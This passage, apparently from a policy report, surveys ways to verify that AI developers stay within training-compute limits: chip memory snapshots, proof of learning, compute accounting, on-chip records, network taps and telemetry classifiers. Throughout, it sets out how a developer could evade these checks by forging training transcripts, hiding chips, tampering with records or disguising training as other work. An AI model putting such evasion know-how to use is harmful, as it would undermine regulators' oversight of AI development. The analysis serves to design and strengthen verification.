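Here ε is the margin of error and δ is the chance that the estimate is too low by more than that margin. With ε at 0.1 percentage points and δ at one in a million, n is about 6.9 million documents. The larger difficulty is that the classifier is public, so a developer can run it on the teacher's text in advance and rewrite or drop whatever it flags. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues acknowledge that when a prover tries to disguise the content, such filters need denser sampling than compute limits do.

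Most of these behavioural tests also need a known teacher. Anthropic, for example, can compare a suspected student with Claude and check its own request logs. When the teacher is a secret model belonging to the same developer, no outsider has its weights, its private data or a record of its outputs. Unless a whistleblower supplies them, investigators would have a better chance of finding the computation used to train the teacher. At 40 percent of peak speed, a 10^26 FLOP training run for the teacher would occupy 20,000 H100 chips for almost five months, while the student would need the same chips for just over four days.

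## Matching chip snapshots to training transcripts

The chips that trained a secret teacher model would have held its weights in memory for months. Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* gave the first detailed design for using that fact to show that a developer had not carried out a forbidden run. Chips take snapshots of their memory, and the developer must use the records of a permitted run to explain each one. An unexplained snapshot is evidence of a hidden run. The design assumes that a developer would break the rules only if it could still appear to follow them.

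### How the scheme works

Large models do not fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide the weights among many chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) pauses the chip, copies its share of the weights to the developer's storage and hashes them to produce the weight snapshot. The firmware either keeps the snapshot on the chip, in memory that no other software can write to, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts. The copied weights stay with the developer, so the verifier cannot read them. The timing has to be random because a developer who knew when the next snapshot was due could load harmless weights just before it.

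Chipmakers would have to build chips that run only signed firmware, and then sign only versions that take snapshots. Nvidia used a similar mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics chips.

The developer also keeps a training transcript for each run and reports hashes of the transcript along with each snapshot. Small runs need transcripts too, because without one the verifier cannot tell whether the weights on a chip are from a small model or are part of a large one.

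Inspectors then choose chips at random from an inventory. They can visit the data centre or have the servers shipped to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, which shows that the developer has not secretly sold it. They also compare the stored snapshots with the developer's reports and look for signs of tampering.

The developer and the verifier test a transcript on a computing cluster that both trust. The developer loads the original weights, and the cluster confirms that their hash exactly matches the snapshot's. The cluster then reruns the training from an earlier saved copy of the weights, as in proof of learning. The rerun only has to come close to the recorded weights, because rounding prevents an exact repeat. If the transcript passes, the verifier can use it to check the run's compute, its data or the share of its steps that used reinforcement learning.

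### From permitted runs to a negative claim

The verifier checks for forbidden runs indirectly, by accounting for what the chips did and looking for snapshots that no declared run explains. Suppose a developer owns 1,000 chips, uses them all for training and declares three permitted runs. At one snapshot per chip every ten days, the chips produce about 3,000 snapshots in a month. If the declared runs explain all 3,000, the chips had no time left for a large fourth run. If the developer had used 200 of the chips for a hidden run all month, about 600 snapshots would match none of the declared runs.

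The developer could try to keep those 200 chips out of the inventory, which supply-chain monitoring is meant to prevent. It could also tamper with their records, which inspections are meant to reveal, or invent a transcript for them, which transcript tests are meant to catch.

This avoids the two-worlds argument because the verifier has an inventory of chips that the developer did not write, and inspectors can visit the chips it lists. Shavit also encourages companies to publish hashed transcripts as a first step, but accepts that these alone would not show that the companies had trained nothing else.

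### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors do not need to visit every chip, because a large run uses many chips and they need to find only one. Shavit calculates the number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period as

s ≥ (T_m / T) × ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

where q is the chance that one inspected chip provides evidence of the run:

q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

The table defines the symbols and gives values for one case. The run is the size Shavit projected for a 280-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, and the chip speed is roughly the peak of an H100.

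| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H | Size of the run to catch | 9.9×10^24 FLOP |
| a | Operations one chip performs in a day | 8.64×10^19 FLOP (10^15 a second) |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Number of chips the developer owns | 100,000 |
| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Monitoring period | 30 days |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
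| q | Chance that one inspected chip provides evidence | 0.00298 |
| s | Chips to inspect in each period | 63.4 |

The run takes H/a, or about 114,600 chip-days. Spread over a year, that work occupies 314 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.314 percent chance of having taken part. A chip that took part has a 95 percent chance (1 − e^(−3)) of having recorded at least one snapshot in 30 days. The product of these two probabilities is q.

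If inspectors check n chips over the year, the chance that every check misses the run is (1 − q)^n. Setting this to 10 percent gives n ≈ 770. Multiplying by T_m/T gives about 63 inspections every 30 days.

The 90 percent chance of detection therefore builds up slowly. The first round of inspections has only a 17 percent chance of finding the run, and after six months the chance is 68 percent. A developer could finish in 30 days by using about 3,800 chips, but a single round of inspections would then have about a 90 percent chance of finding one of them. Shavit calculates that using fewer chips and stretching a run to 100 times its length would reduce the chance of detection by less than 5 percent.

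A 90 percent chance of catching a hidden run is different from 90 percent confidence that a developer is honest. A regulator who put the chance of a hidden run at 20 percent at the start of the year would lower that estimate to about 2.4 percent after finding nothing.

H in the formula counts only compute used beyond the legal limit. A snapshot from before the run reached the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. If the limit is 9.9×10^24 FLOP, the 90 percent guarantee therefore applies only to runs that reach twice that, or 1.98×10^25 FLOP. To catch a run by the time it reached 9.9×10^24 FLOP, the verifier could set H to half that amount. If the second half of the run took a year, this would require about 1,540 inspections.

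The workload depends heavily on where a government sets the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements, four of which would prohibit runs above a fixed size. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. Putting these values into the formula, with the other assumptions unchanged, gives:

| H | Chips that could do this much in a year | Inspections a year among 100,000 chips |
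|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 32 | 7,641 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 317 | 763 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 31,710 | 7 |

Several companies could also contribute a few chips each to a shared run, perhaps under orders from their government, so the verifier would have to treat all their chips as one pool. Shavit estimates that finding a run of about 10^25 FLOP among 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 active inspectors in 2021.

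### Chips missing from the inventory

The formula takes the number of chips, C, as given. The run in the worked case needs 314 chips at full speed, or about 0.3 percent of the 100,000. If those 314 chips were missing from the inventory, the inspectors could not select them, and the chance of detection would be zero even if they inspected all 100,000 listed chips.

Real training runs do not reach full speed. At 40 percent of full speed, the same run would need 785 chips, or about 0.8 percent of the total. An inventory that listed 99 percent of the chips would still leave out enough to carry out the run. A run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 32 chips at full speed, or 80 at 40 percent, and those 80 would fit in ten eight-chip servers.

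Inspections do little to reveal such an error. An inspector can confirm that a listed chip exists and that its owner still has it, but cannot work out from a sample of listed chips how many unlisted ones there are. The guarantee therefore depends on Shavit's third measure, tracking chips from the factory to each owner, which would have to be accurate to a fraction of a percent.

### Why a snapshot needs a single explanation

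Even if inspectors find a snapshot from a forbidden run, the developer could escape detection by presenting a second transcript, for a permitted run, that ends in the same weights. The developer would have to construct this match deliberately, because an accidental one is effectively impossible. Even with each weight rounded to a single bit, a chip's share of the weights could take far more than 2^1,000,000 values.

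Choi and colleagues, including Shavit, divide the problem into two conditions. Faithfulness means that the declared checkpoints came from training on the declared data, so a developer who invented checkpoints would violate it. Uniqueness means that the developer cannot find a different dataset that would produce the same weights through honest training. If the developer did find one, rerunning the training on it would not expose the substitution, because every step would be correct.

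Proof of learning addresses an easier problem, which is settling disputes over who owns a model when a thief has the final weights but not the original transcript. A forgery that costs more than training a model is of little use to such a thief. A developer hiding a forbidden run, by contrast, has the true transcript and may be willing to pay twice the cost of the run to conceal it. Shavit therefore defines a stricter requirement, which he calls proof of training transcript, and leaves finding a secure and efficient method to future work.

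Some restrictions on how developers train would make forgery harder. Without them, a developer could describe one run of 1.2×10^25 FLOP as four runs of 3×10^24, each starting where the last one ended. Shavit would require every run to start from weights generated from a short seed, an idea that Choi and colleagues developed into the seed protocol. The firmware could also record a hash of the settings and training data at the start of a run. The developer could not choose false data to match later snapshots, because it would not yet know what those snapshots will be. Both the seed protocol and this hash work less well for reinforcement learning.

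The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret. The developer has to commit to a transcript before learning how the verifier will examine it, so even an imperfect set of tests may deter a cautious developer from cheating. Shavit compares this to nuclear inspectors' practice of not revealing all their methods.

### Whether the checks can be proved secure

Researchers have forged training records that passed early proof-of-learning checks. The method's seven inventors and a new lead author responded with *On the Fundamental Limits of Formally (Dis)Proving Robustness in Proof-of-Learning* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They concluded that nobody can currently prove the method either secure or insecure, because the answer depends on several unsolved problems.

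One problem is that noise prevents the verifier's rerun from exactly reproducing the developer's weights, so the verifier must accept any result within a certain distance of them. That distance must be large enough for honest developers to pass but small enough to catch false steps. Fang and colleagues prove that for any desired pass rate among honest steps, there is a smallest distance that achieves it. But they do not know how to calculate it, because the noise varies with the hardware, the software and the stage of training.

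A fixed distance also ignores direction. If a training step changes the weights only slightly, a declared step in the opposite direction could still end within the permitted distance of the rerun. Fang and colleagues suggest making the distance proportional to the size of the step. With a tolerance of half the step's length, for example, the declared and rerun steps could differ in direction by at most 30 degrees. This improves on a fixed distance, but they do not claim it is the best possible rule.

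A verifier that checks only some of the steps can also miss errors, because nobody knows how to choose a small set of steps that is sure to contain an error whenever the run does. The original method checked the largest changes in the weights, on the theory that forged records would contain unusually large jumps, but the size of one step is weak evidence of whether the others are valid.

The hardest problem is an open question in learning theory. Nobody knows whether having a neural network's final weights makes it easier to find another valid sequence of training steps that produces them. Proof of learning works only if finding one takes more compute than the original training. Shavit's scheme needs a stronger guarantee, because the developer it is meant to catch may be willing to use that extra compute.

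Fang and colleagues conclude that secure methods will probably have to rely more on cryptography, especially commitments to the dataset. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (2026) cites their 2023 conference paper, *Proof-of-learning is currently more broken than you think*. The June 2026 design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues follows the direction Fang and colleagues recommend, and its fixed order of addition removes the need for a noise tolerance.

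### Tests on small language models

Choi and colleagues took a more practical approach and looked for signs that a transcript was false. Their main test uses the fact that a language model briefly remembers the text it has just seen. They measure this for a piece of text d and a set of weights W as

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out text − loss on d

Held-out text is text the developer did not use for training, and a lower loss means the model predicts the text better. A positive M therefore suggests that the model was trained on d.

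They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model on about 8.8 billion tokens and saved its weights every 1,000 steps, dividing the run into 18 segments. On average, M was highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on a piece of text, then gradually fell. This pattern disappeared when they compared the checkpoints with a false data order. The pattern also appeared in Pythia, a family of models whose makers published the exact order of the training data, and was clearer in the one-billion-parameter version than in the 70-million-parameter one.

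A verifier can use this pattern to check whether the model trained on the declared data at the declared time. The method detected the joined and interpolated runs described earlier. It can also estimate how much of the declared data a developer skipped. Suppose the change in M falls below some threshold for 10 percent of held-out texts. Skipped text should behave like held-out text, so about 10 percent of it should also fall below the threshold. If only 2 percent of the declared text does, the developer can have skipped at most about 20 percent of it. In 20 repetitions using 1 percent of the data, this estimate distinguished honest segments from ones in which Choi and colleagues had skipped as little as 5 percent.

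Undeclared extra data matters more for a compute limit, and the memory test cannot detect it because the verifier does not have the extra text. Choi and colleagues added either 50 percent more text of the same kind or 5 percent more as computer code to a single segment, which amounted to about 2.8 and about 0.3 percent of the whole run's data. In both cases the weights changed by an unusual amount in that segment, and rerunning the segment confirmed that the declared data did not lead to the declared weights.

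If the developer spreads the extra data evenly, no segment stands out, but almost any segment the verifier reruns will give the wrong result. The method is weakest against modest additions to a few segments. Such additions use little compute, so they matter less for a limit on training compute than for a rule against training on, say, copyrighted text or hidden instructions.

The memory tests take about 1.3 percent of the training compute. They require four calculations of the model's loss on 1 percent of the data, and each calculation takes about a third as many operations as training on the same text (4 × 0.01 × 1/3). Rerunning one of the 18 segments takes another 5.6 percent of the original compute, although saving the weights more often would make the segments shorter and reduce this figure.

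These results come from small models. By the usual rule of thumb, the GPT-2 run took about 6.5×10^18 FLOP, around 1.5 million times less than the run in the worked case. The memory effect grew stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but it weakened towards the end of training, when each step changes the weights less. Choi and colleagues describe their tests as an opening proposal and do not claim to have tried every attack.

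### Chips and work outside the scheme

Even with perfect transcript tests, the scheme would cover only chips that take snapshots. By 2023, manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Shavit notes that governments may be unable to upgrade these chips or even find them. Consumer graphics cards can also train models, though less efficiently. The scheme therefore cannot reliably detect runs small enough to be done on these older chips and consumer cards. This limit should matter less as the old chips become outdated, provided that the runs of concern keep growing.

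Owners also use AI chips for other work, such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no straightforward way for firmware to tell this work from training. Until someone finds one, his guarantee applies only to the chips that a developer allows the verifier to monitor. He also thought that schools and small research groups might need an exemption from the burden of keeping transcripts. Exempting even 1 percent of the 100,000 chips in the worked case would leave 1,000 unmonitored. In a year at full speed, they could perform about 3.2×10^25 FLOP, more than three times the compute of the run the inspectors are looking for.

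Software that classifies workloads might eventually narrow the exemption. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten types of model, using measurements such as power use and network traffic. Those tests took place in cooperative settings, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on developers who try to disguise their training as other work.

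Physical tampering is also a problem, because the developer keeps the chips in its own building. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its security features. He relies on inspectors to find the damage afterwards, perhaps helped by tamper-evident packaging. Inspecting for damage would not expose a flaw built in at the factory. If a government suspected a foreign chipmaker of helping the developer, it would also need to examine the chip's design and firmware.

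### What has happened since 2023

No one appears to have built the complete system. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated the snapshot scheme, like proof of learning, as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Scher and Thiergart rated both main parts as medium feasibility, and estimated that recording weights on chips was one to five years away and proving transcripts one to three. They thought recording weights would probably be useful even on existing chips with weaker security.

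Inspections are closer to practical use. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, visits to data centres are possible now. But the paper cites work on AI auditing that describes the most demanding inspections, which include taking sample chips apart and monitoring for deception, as "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Shavit's inspectors would need some of these methods to look for tampering.

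Liu and Sharma's fingerprinting method is the closest thing to a tested transcript system, and it also lets a verifier check whether a run used particular data. But the fingerprints come from software that the trainer chooses to run, whereas Shavit's snapshots would come from every monitored chip. A trainer could therefore submit one run without disclosing another.

Shavit rejected zero-knowledge proofs in 2023 because they were too slow for large training runs, and they still are. If they become fast enough, the ZkAudit system that Allen and colleagues describe could take over part of the trusted cluster's job. A developer first proves that its committed weights came from training on its committed data. An auditor can later request the result of a chosen calculation on the weights and data without seeing either.

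Several later designs no longer rely on firmware inside the chip. Baker and colleagues include on-chip records among their six channels, but warn that states may not trust the suppliers and may have to replace insecure chips. Some of their taps and sensors could work with existing hardware. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Hashing each small packet separately would create an enormous number of records, but to check a single hash covering a whole month, the verifier would have to recompute a month of work.

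These designs still need a way to match the hashes to an honest account of the work. The fingerprinting paper leaves the details of that step to others. Baker and colleagues write that researchers still need to develop tests for data and code designed to fool partial reruns.

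## Accounting for everything known chips did

Shavit's inspectors look for traces of a forbidden run in a sample of chips. In compute accounting, the verifier instead estimates how much computation all the known chips could have done in a given period, then subtracts the work that the developer declared and the verifier checked. A large hidden run would leave some of that computation unaccounted for.

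Baker and colleagues argue that chips are better suited to this kind of accounting than the other things AI developers need. High-end AI chips are fairly specialised and fill large buildings. Datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have too many other uses.

### The balance

The account has four terms:

capacity of the known chips = verified declared work + idle time + unexplained remainder

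Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, so the chips' capacity is 10^5 × 10^15 × 3.15×10^7, or about 3.2×10^27 FLOP. An invented account for the year might look like this:

| Use of the chips | Share of chip-hours | Capacity at full speed (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Declared training | 45% | 1.4×10^27 |
| Declared inference | 35% | 1.1×10^27 |
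| Other declared work, such as climate models | 5% | 1.6×10^26 |
| Idle or under repair | 10% | 3.2×10^26 |
| Unexplained | 5% | 1.6×10^26 |

The unexplained 5 percent equals 5,000 chips working all year. They could perform about 1.6×10^26 FLOP at full speed, or about 6×10^25 at a more realistic 40 percent of full speed. The remainder may be entirely measurement error, but a hidden run of 6×10^25 FLOP would also fit within it, so the verifier can exclude only runs larger than that.

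That would be enough to exclude a hidden run above California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, provided that the chips could not exceed about 63 percent of full speed. If the chips ran at 40 percent of full speed, the verifier would have to reduce the remainder to 0.8 percent to exclude a run at the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, and to 0.08 percent for the proposed ban at 10^24 FLOP. A smaller developer is easier to check, because with 10,000 chips a 5 percent remainder would allow a run of about 6×10^24 FLOP, which is below the European threshold.

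Checking more often does not solve the problem by itself. A monthly account with the same 5 percent uncertainty would leave only about 5×10^24 FLOP unexplained, but a developer could save the weights at the end of each month and continue the run in the next. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained compute over the length of the longest run it wants to rule out.

The source of the uncertainty also matters. If 100,000 separate meters each had an independent random error of 5 percent, the errors would mostly cancel, and the total would be off by about 0.02 percent. But if the verifier misjudged the efficiency of one chip model by 5 percent, every estimate for that model would be wrong in the same direction, and adding meters would not reduce the error.

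### Measuring busy hours and operations

Capacity is the easiest term to estimate, but Baker and colleagues warn that a chipmaker working with the developer could understate the chips' top speed. They suggest comparing the chips with known ones or, for more precision, taking a sample apart layer by layer and scanning the circuits.

To separate idle time from work, the verifier can meter the electricity supply to each server. Cloud companies also record which customers used which chips and for how long, since they charge by the hour. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates these billing records as usable now, but they cover one company at a time and leave out developers that own their chips.

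The hard part is working out how much computation a busy chip did. Baker and colleagues say that chips can run at anywhere from less than 1 percent to about 90 percent of their top speed, depending on the task, the hardware and the quality of the software. They describe three ways to deal with this uncertainty.

One is to assume that the developer worked efficiently. The verifier converts the declared operations into chip-hours:

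chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (top speed per hour × assumed utilisation)

Suppose the developer declares a run of 3.8×10^25 FLOP, the size of Llama 3.1 405B, and the verifier assumes 50 percent utilisation. The run then accounts for about 21 million chip-hours. If the developer achieved only 40 percent, it used 26 million, so an honest developer would have about 5 million chip-hours it could not explain. If the verifier instead assumed 40 percent and the developer achieved 50 percent, the developer could use about 5 million chip-hours for something else without the verifier seeing a discrepancy. At 50 percent utilisation, that is enough for a hidden run of 9.5×10^24 FLOP.

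Baker and colleagues therefore recommend setting a high estimate, close to the best that developers achieve in practice, and offering technical help to those who fall short. Since training commonly reaches about 50 percent of top speed, they expect limited room for secret improvement.

Another way is to estimate operations from electricity use:

N = ∫ P(t) × E(M(t)) dt

Here P is the power the chip draws at time t, and E is the number of operations it performs per unit of energy. E depends on other measurements M, such as temperature. An H100 drawing 700 watts while performing 4×10^14 operations a second does about 5.7×10^11 operations per joule. But a chip also uses power to move data and loses some through leakage. Its efficiency changes with the clock speed, the precision of the arithmetic and the numbers it is processing. If the 100,000 chips ran at 40 percent of full speed all year and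 the verifier's value for E were 10 percent too low, the estimate would miss about 1.3×10^26 FLOP.

Chips also use power for operations that developers repeat to save memory, which a count based on the model's design leaves out. To keep this count comparable with one estimated from power, the verifier could cap or forbid these repeats. Forbidding them would make training considerably less efficient. Inference doesn't normally repeat operations this way, so Baker and colleagues consider the method easier to apply there.

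In the last method, the verifier compares power use and data traffic over time with the pattern the declared job should produce, and counts only the chip-hours that fit. It can work out the expected pattern by running the job on similar hardware or modeling it mathematically. Baker and colleagues note that researchers still need to find out how easily someone could disguise one job as another.

A few standard power meters can measure a whole data centre, but the verifier then has to subtract the power used by cooling, ordinary processors and network equipment, which introduces error. Metering each AI chip avoids that error but may require changes to the servers. In either case, inspectors have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

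### Records made by the chips

Outside measurements would matter less if the verifier could trust the chips to record their own work. Baker and colleagues outline a system based on secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved system software. Each chip also holds a secret key for signing records, which the developer cannot read or replace. The system has four steps:

1. The developer loads a job, states whether it is training or inference, and identifies where the weights and data will be in memory.
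2. The system software checks this statement against the code and the data as the job runs.
3. The chip signs a certificate that describes the job and gives the chip-hours it took.
4. The chip adds one to a counter in protected storage.

The verifier later requests a signed counter reading from each chip. The request includes a new random number, so the developer cannot send an old reading. If the counter reads 1,204 and the developer provides 1,203 certificates, one is missing. The verifier can also add up the chip-hours on the certificates and compare the total with the hours the chip ran. If the chips are trustworthy, the number of hours not covered by certificates could be very small.

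Current chips do not deserve that trust. Baker and colleagues report that a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security module in 2020. In 2024, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in the security technologies that Intel and AMD use for similar purposes. The experts Baker and colleagues interviewed generally favoured having a region of circuitry reserved for security, which Nvidia's AI chips lack. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a circuit flaw after selling a chip, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

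H100s already have counters for operations, memory use and data traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes adapting them as the cheapest route to on-chip metering but the weakest against a determined adversary, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can access them. The paper also describes a proposal to spread 10,000 security blocks across each chip, each of which would count down a licensed allowance of computation. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, and together they would add about 0.5 percent to the 80 billion transistors of an H100, but no single protective casing would enclose them.

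Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, separate the record-keeping from the AI chip. A second chip, called the guarantee processor, sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors the instructions and data that pass in and out. It could keep a running total of operations without counting any twice. It would be easier to protect than thousands of scattered blocks, but one successful attack on it would defeat the whole system. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

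*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), the last paper in a series on flexHEGs commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, considers how rival states could come to trust such a device. The states might design it together and justify each choice, which would make it harder to hide a weakness. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each build a guarantee processor and require the outputs to match, so that neither could exploit a flaw in its own processor unnoticed. They would still need an enclosure that both trusted, perhaps one bloc's casing inside the other's.

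Factories could also introduce flaws, so Aarne and Petrie propose stationing representatives of each bloc there and testing a random sample of finished devices. If inspectors tested one device in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices at that stage. That would seriously deter altering chips in bulk, but a single altered chip would almost certainly pass. This matters little for compute accounting, because one chip can do only a tiny part of a large run. It would matter more if the device had to prevent anyone from copying a model.

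### Network taps and recomputed samples

A verifier who does not trust the chips can watch the cables between them. The June 2026 design for proving one run uses a network tap to check traffic that the developer has declared. For compute accounting, taps must cover every connection, including those that no declared run uses.

Taps close to the chips would capture the most, but each would have to handle terabytes of data a second on proprietary connections. Between servers, the rate falls to around 100 gigabytes a second. Even then, a one-terabyte disk would fill in ten seconds, so Baker and colleagues expect the taps to keep only a random sample or to process the traffic immediately. The verifier would then have to confirm from the sample that the cluster ran the declared program and nothing else, which they call an unsolved problem.

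Cankaya's 2026 system overview proposes drawing a boundary around each group of chips to reduce the traffic a verifier has to monitor. The verifier would tap only the connections that cross the boundary. For inference, a group might contain a few hundred chips. The high-speed traffic between them stays inside the boundary, and mostly text, files and instructions cross it.

When a user's question enters the group and the answer leaves it, the tap hashes both, along with everything else on the cable. The developer receives a copy of the hashes, checks that they contain nothing extra and keeps the original data. It also lists which hashes belong to which job. Months later, the verifier can pick this answer at random and ask for the data behind it. Three computers inside the data centre, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party, then rerun the declared model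 on the question and release a result only if they agree.

Cankaya aims for every answer leaving the group to follow from what entered it. A developer could still try to send information out some other way, such as by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks keeping such leaks below a few kilobits a second is more realistic than stopping them completely. At one kilobit a second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about 250 years. The taps could therefore make a hidden run useless even if the verifier could not measure exactly how busy the chips were, as long as guards also stopped anyone from carrying out a disk.

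Training is harder to enclose because it can involve the whole cluster. The verifier would have to draw a much larger boundary or tap the high-speed connections inside the cluster. Cankaya's cost estimate for taps at the boundary also assumes that total traffic is no more than about a hundred times the text that users send and receive, and nobody has published measurements to test that assumption.

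The verifier can recompute a random sample of the records, as it does with the steps of a single run. The sample size it needs does not depend on the size of the data centre. After 3,000 checks without a failure, the verifier can be 95 percent confident that no more than 0.1 percent of the records are false. If each record represents the same amount of computation, 0.1 percent of the capacity in the example is about 3×10^24 FLOP, much less than the 1.6×10^26 FLOP left by a 5 percent uncertainty about what the chips did.

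Recomputation checks only the "verified declared work" in the balance. Sampling can make that term very reliable, but it does not reduce the unexplained remainder.

A developer could also exaggerate the compute behind genuine results, for example by counting one job twice, which would make the unaccounted compute look smaller than it was. Baker and colleagues propose searching for near-duplicate jobs, inspecting the code for unnecessary steps, and recomputing intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider unnecessary steps the hardest of these problems.

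### Tasks that occupy a chip

A verifier can try to leave a chip no spare capacity for undeclared work, rather than measure what the chip did. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on verifying that data centres only run inference, describes a version that uses the developer's ordinary work. The verifier reruns a sample of declared requests, records the chip time and memory they need, scales the result up to all declared requests, and compares the total with the servers' capacity. The essay calls this proof of work or proof of memory, although it is a form of compute accounting.

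In a memory challenge, the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data that cannot be compressed, then asks for the contents of randomly chosen positions. If the machine had deleted part of the data to make room for a model, it would fail some requests or have to fetch the answers from elsewhere. Cankaya estimates that reading local memory takes about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server adds one or two microseconds. A precise enough timer could detect the difference, but nobody has yet demonstrated this over a data centre's network.

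The challenge has to fill almost all the memory. In the essay's example, a rack of 100 chips with 192 gigabytes each has 19.2 terabytes of memory. A one-gigabyte model takes up 0.005 percent of that, so the verifier has to account for 99.995 percent of the memory to be sure no such model remains.

These methods set a lower limit on what a machine has done or stored. They become an upper limit on everything else only if the verifier knows the machine's full capacity:

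other use ≤ known capacity − proven use

Suppose a chip can perform 10^15 operations a second, or 3.6×10^18 in an hour. If the developer proves that the chip performed 3.4×10^18 operations in that hour, at most 2×10^17 remain for anything else. But if the chip is really twice as fast as the verifier believes, it could have performed 3.8×10^18 unproved operations, more than the number it proved. It could also have done hidden work if a second, unrecorded chip performed the proved operations in its place. A memory challenge has the same weakness, because an undeclared disk could hold a model while the known memory was full of random data.

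The verifier therefore needs to inspect the machine, confirm its specifications and make sure it answers without outside help. If the verifier just sent a challenge to a developer with an unknown amount of hardware, a correct answer would show only that the developer owned enough to produce it.

Filling memory also interrupts useful work. Cankaya estimates that filling the working memory of a group of chips would take tens of minutes, and filling its disks would take hours. The essay suggests wiping memory every few minutes so that servers cannot build up the stored data that training needs. At Cankaya's speeds, each wipe would take longer than the interval between wipes. A practical version would need much faster wiping or servers without disks, and would probably be easier to use on chips that were supposed to be idle. During an agreed pause in training, for instance, a verifier could fill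 the chips' memory and check it periodically without delaying customers.

### Verifying inference and other work

A regulator concerned about training still needs the verifier to check inference, because any unchecked work becomes part of the unexplained remainder. A developer can switch the same chips between inference and training by loading different software. If the verifier accepted the training in the example account but could not check the inference, the unexplained share would rise from 5 to 40 percent. At 40 percent utilisation, that would be enough for 5×10^26 FLOP of hidden training, 50 times the European threshold.

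Inference is also difficult to measure in chip-hours. When a model generates an answer one token at a time, the chip often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic. A chip might be busy for an hour but perform only 10 percent of the operations it could have. The verifier must then determine whether the other 90 percent was unavailable or whether better software could have used it for something else. Cankaya suggests simulating how much memory, data traffic and arithmetic the declared work requires and comparing the results with the amount of text produced. This part of the overview is a brief sketch, pending other researchers' unpublished work.

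To recompute inference, the verifier needs the users' questions, which may contain medical records or business secrets. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would cost around 0.01 percent as much as the inference. They suggest limiting the privacy risk by keeping the data for only a few days, letting large customers store their own, or exempting small customers. Exempting small customers brings back some of the uncertainty, because they might not notice if a developer answered with a smaller model than it claimed and used the saved compute elsewhere.

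Work such as climate modelling needs its own checks. The verifier can sometimes rerun a simulation from one saved state to the next, much as it reruns part of a training run. If the work is not secret, the developer can show it to the verifier. Otherwise, Baker and colleagues suggest moving it to chips not specialised for AI or redesigning it to use neural networks, which the verifier can check with the same methods as other AI work. Either change would considerably burden scientists who don't work on frontier AI.

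### Telling training from other work by telemetry

Telemetry means routine measurements such as power use, temperature, memory activity and network traffic. If it could reliably distinguish training from other work, the verifier might not have to recompute inference at all.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites the best-known figure, 95 percent accuracy, from earlier work. The most recent system Cankaya describes is an AI agent built by Hausenloy and Li. It reads a record of the chips' power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature, judges whether they were training or running a model, estimates the model's size and lists its reasons. Cankaya gives no accuracy figures for it.

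A classifier with 95 percent accuracy would still make too many mistakes to account for everything the chips did. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and the classifier mislabels 5 percent of the training jobs and 5 percent of the others. It would correctly flag 95 training jobs and miss five. It would also wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900 jobs, so about five out of six flags would be false. The five missed jobs could matter more than all the rest if one were very large.

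The figure also comes from cooperative tests. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that accuracy falls when several cloud companies share a training run, and it found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use alone.

A meter for a whole building could miss a small training run. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, or 150 kilowatts on average. The 100,000 chips in the example would draw about 70 megawatts at 700 watts each, so a run like BLOOM's would add only about 0.2 percent, which normal variation in other work could easily hide.

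Baker and colleagues conclude that classification gives too little detail to complete any of their four verification tasks. It could still help a verifier choose which jobs to recompute. If the developer describes a job as inference but its power pattern resembles training, the verifier has a good reason to ask for the data.

### Readiness

Researchers disagree about how soon any of this could work, partly because they have different equipment in mind. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* assesses 20 mechanisms and finds that those most needed for treaties, including on-chip metering and proof of training, are the least mature. It cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. The paper warns that chip manufacturing may become less concentrated in the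 meantime, which would make new chips harder to control.

| Evidence | Contribution to the account | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Chip-hours used by each customer | Usable now |
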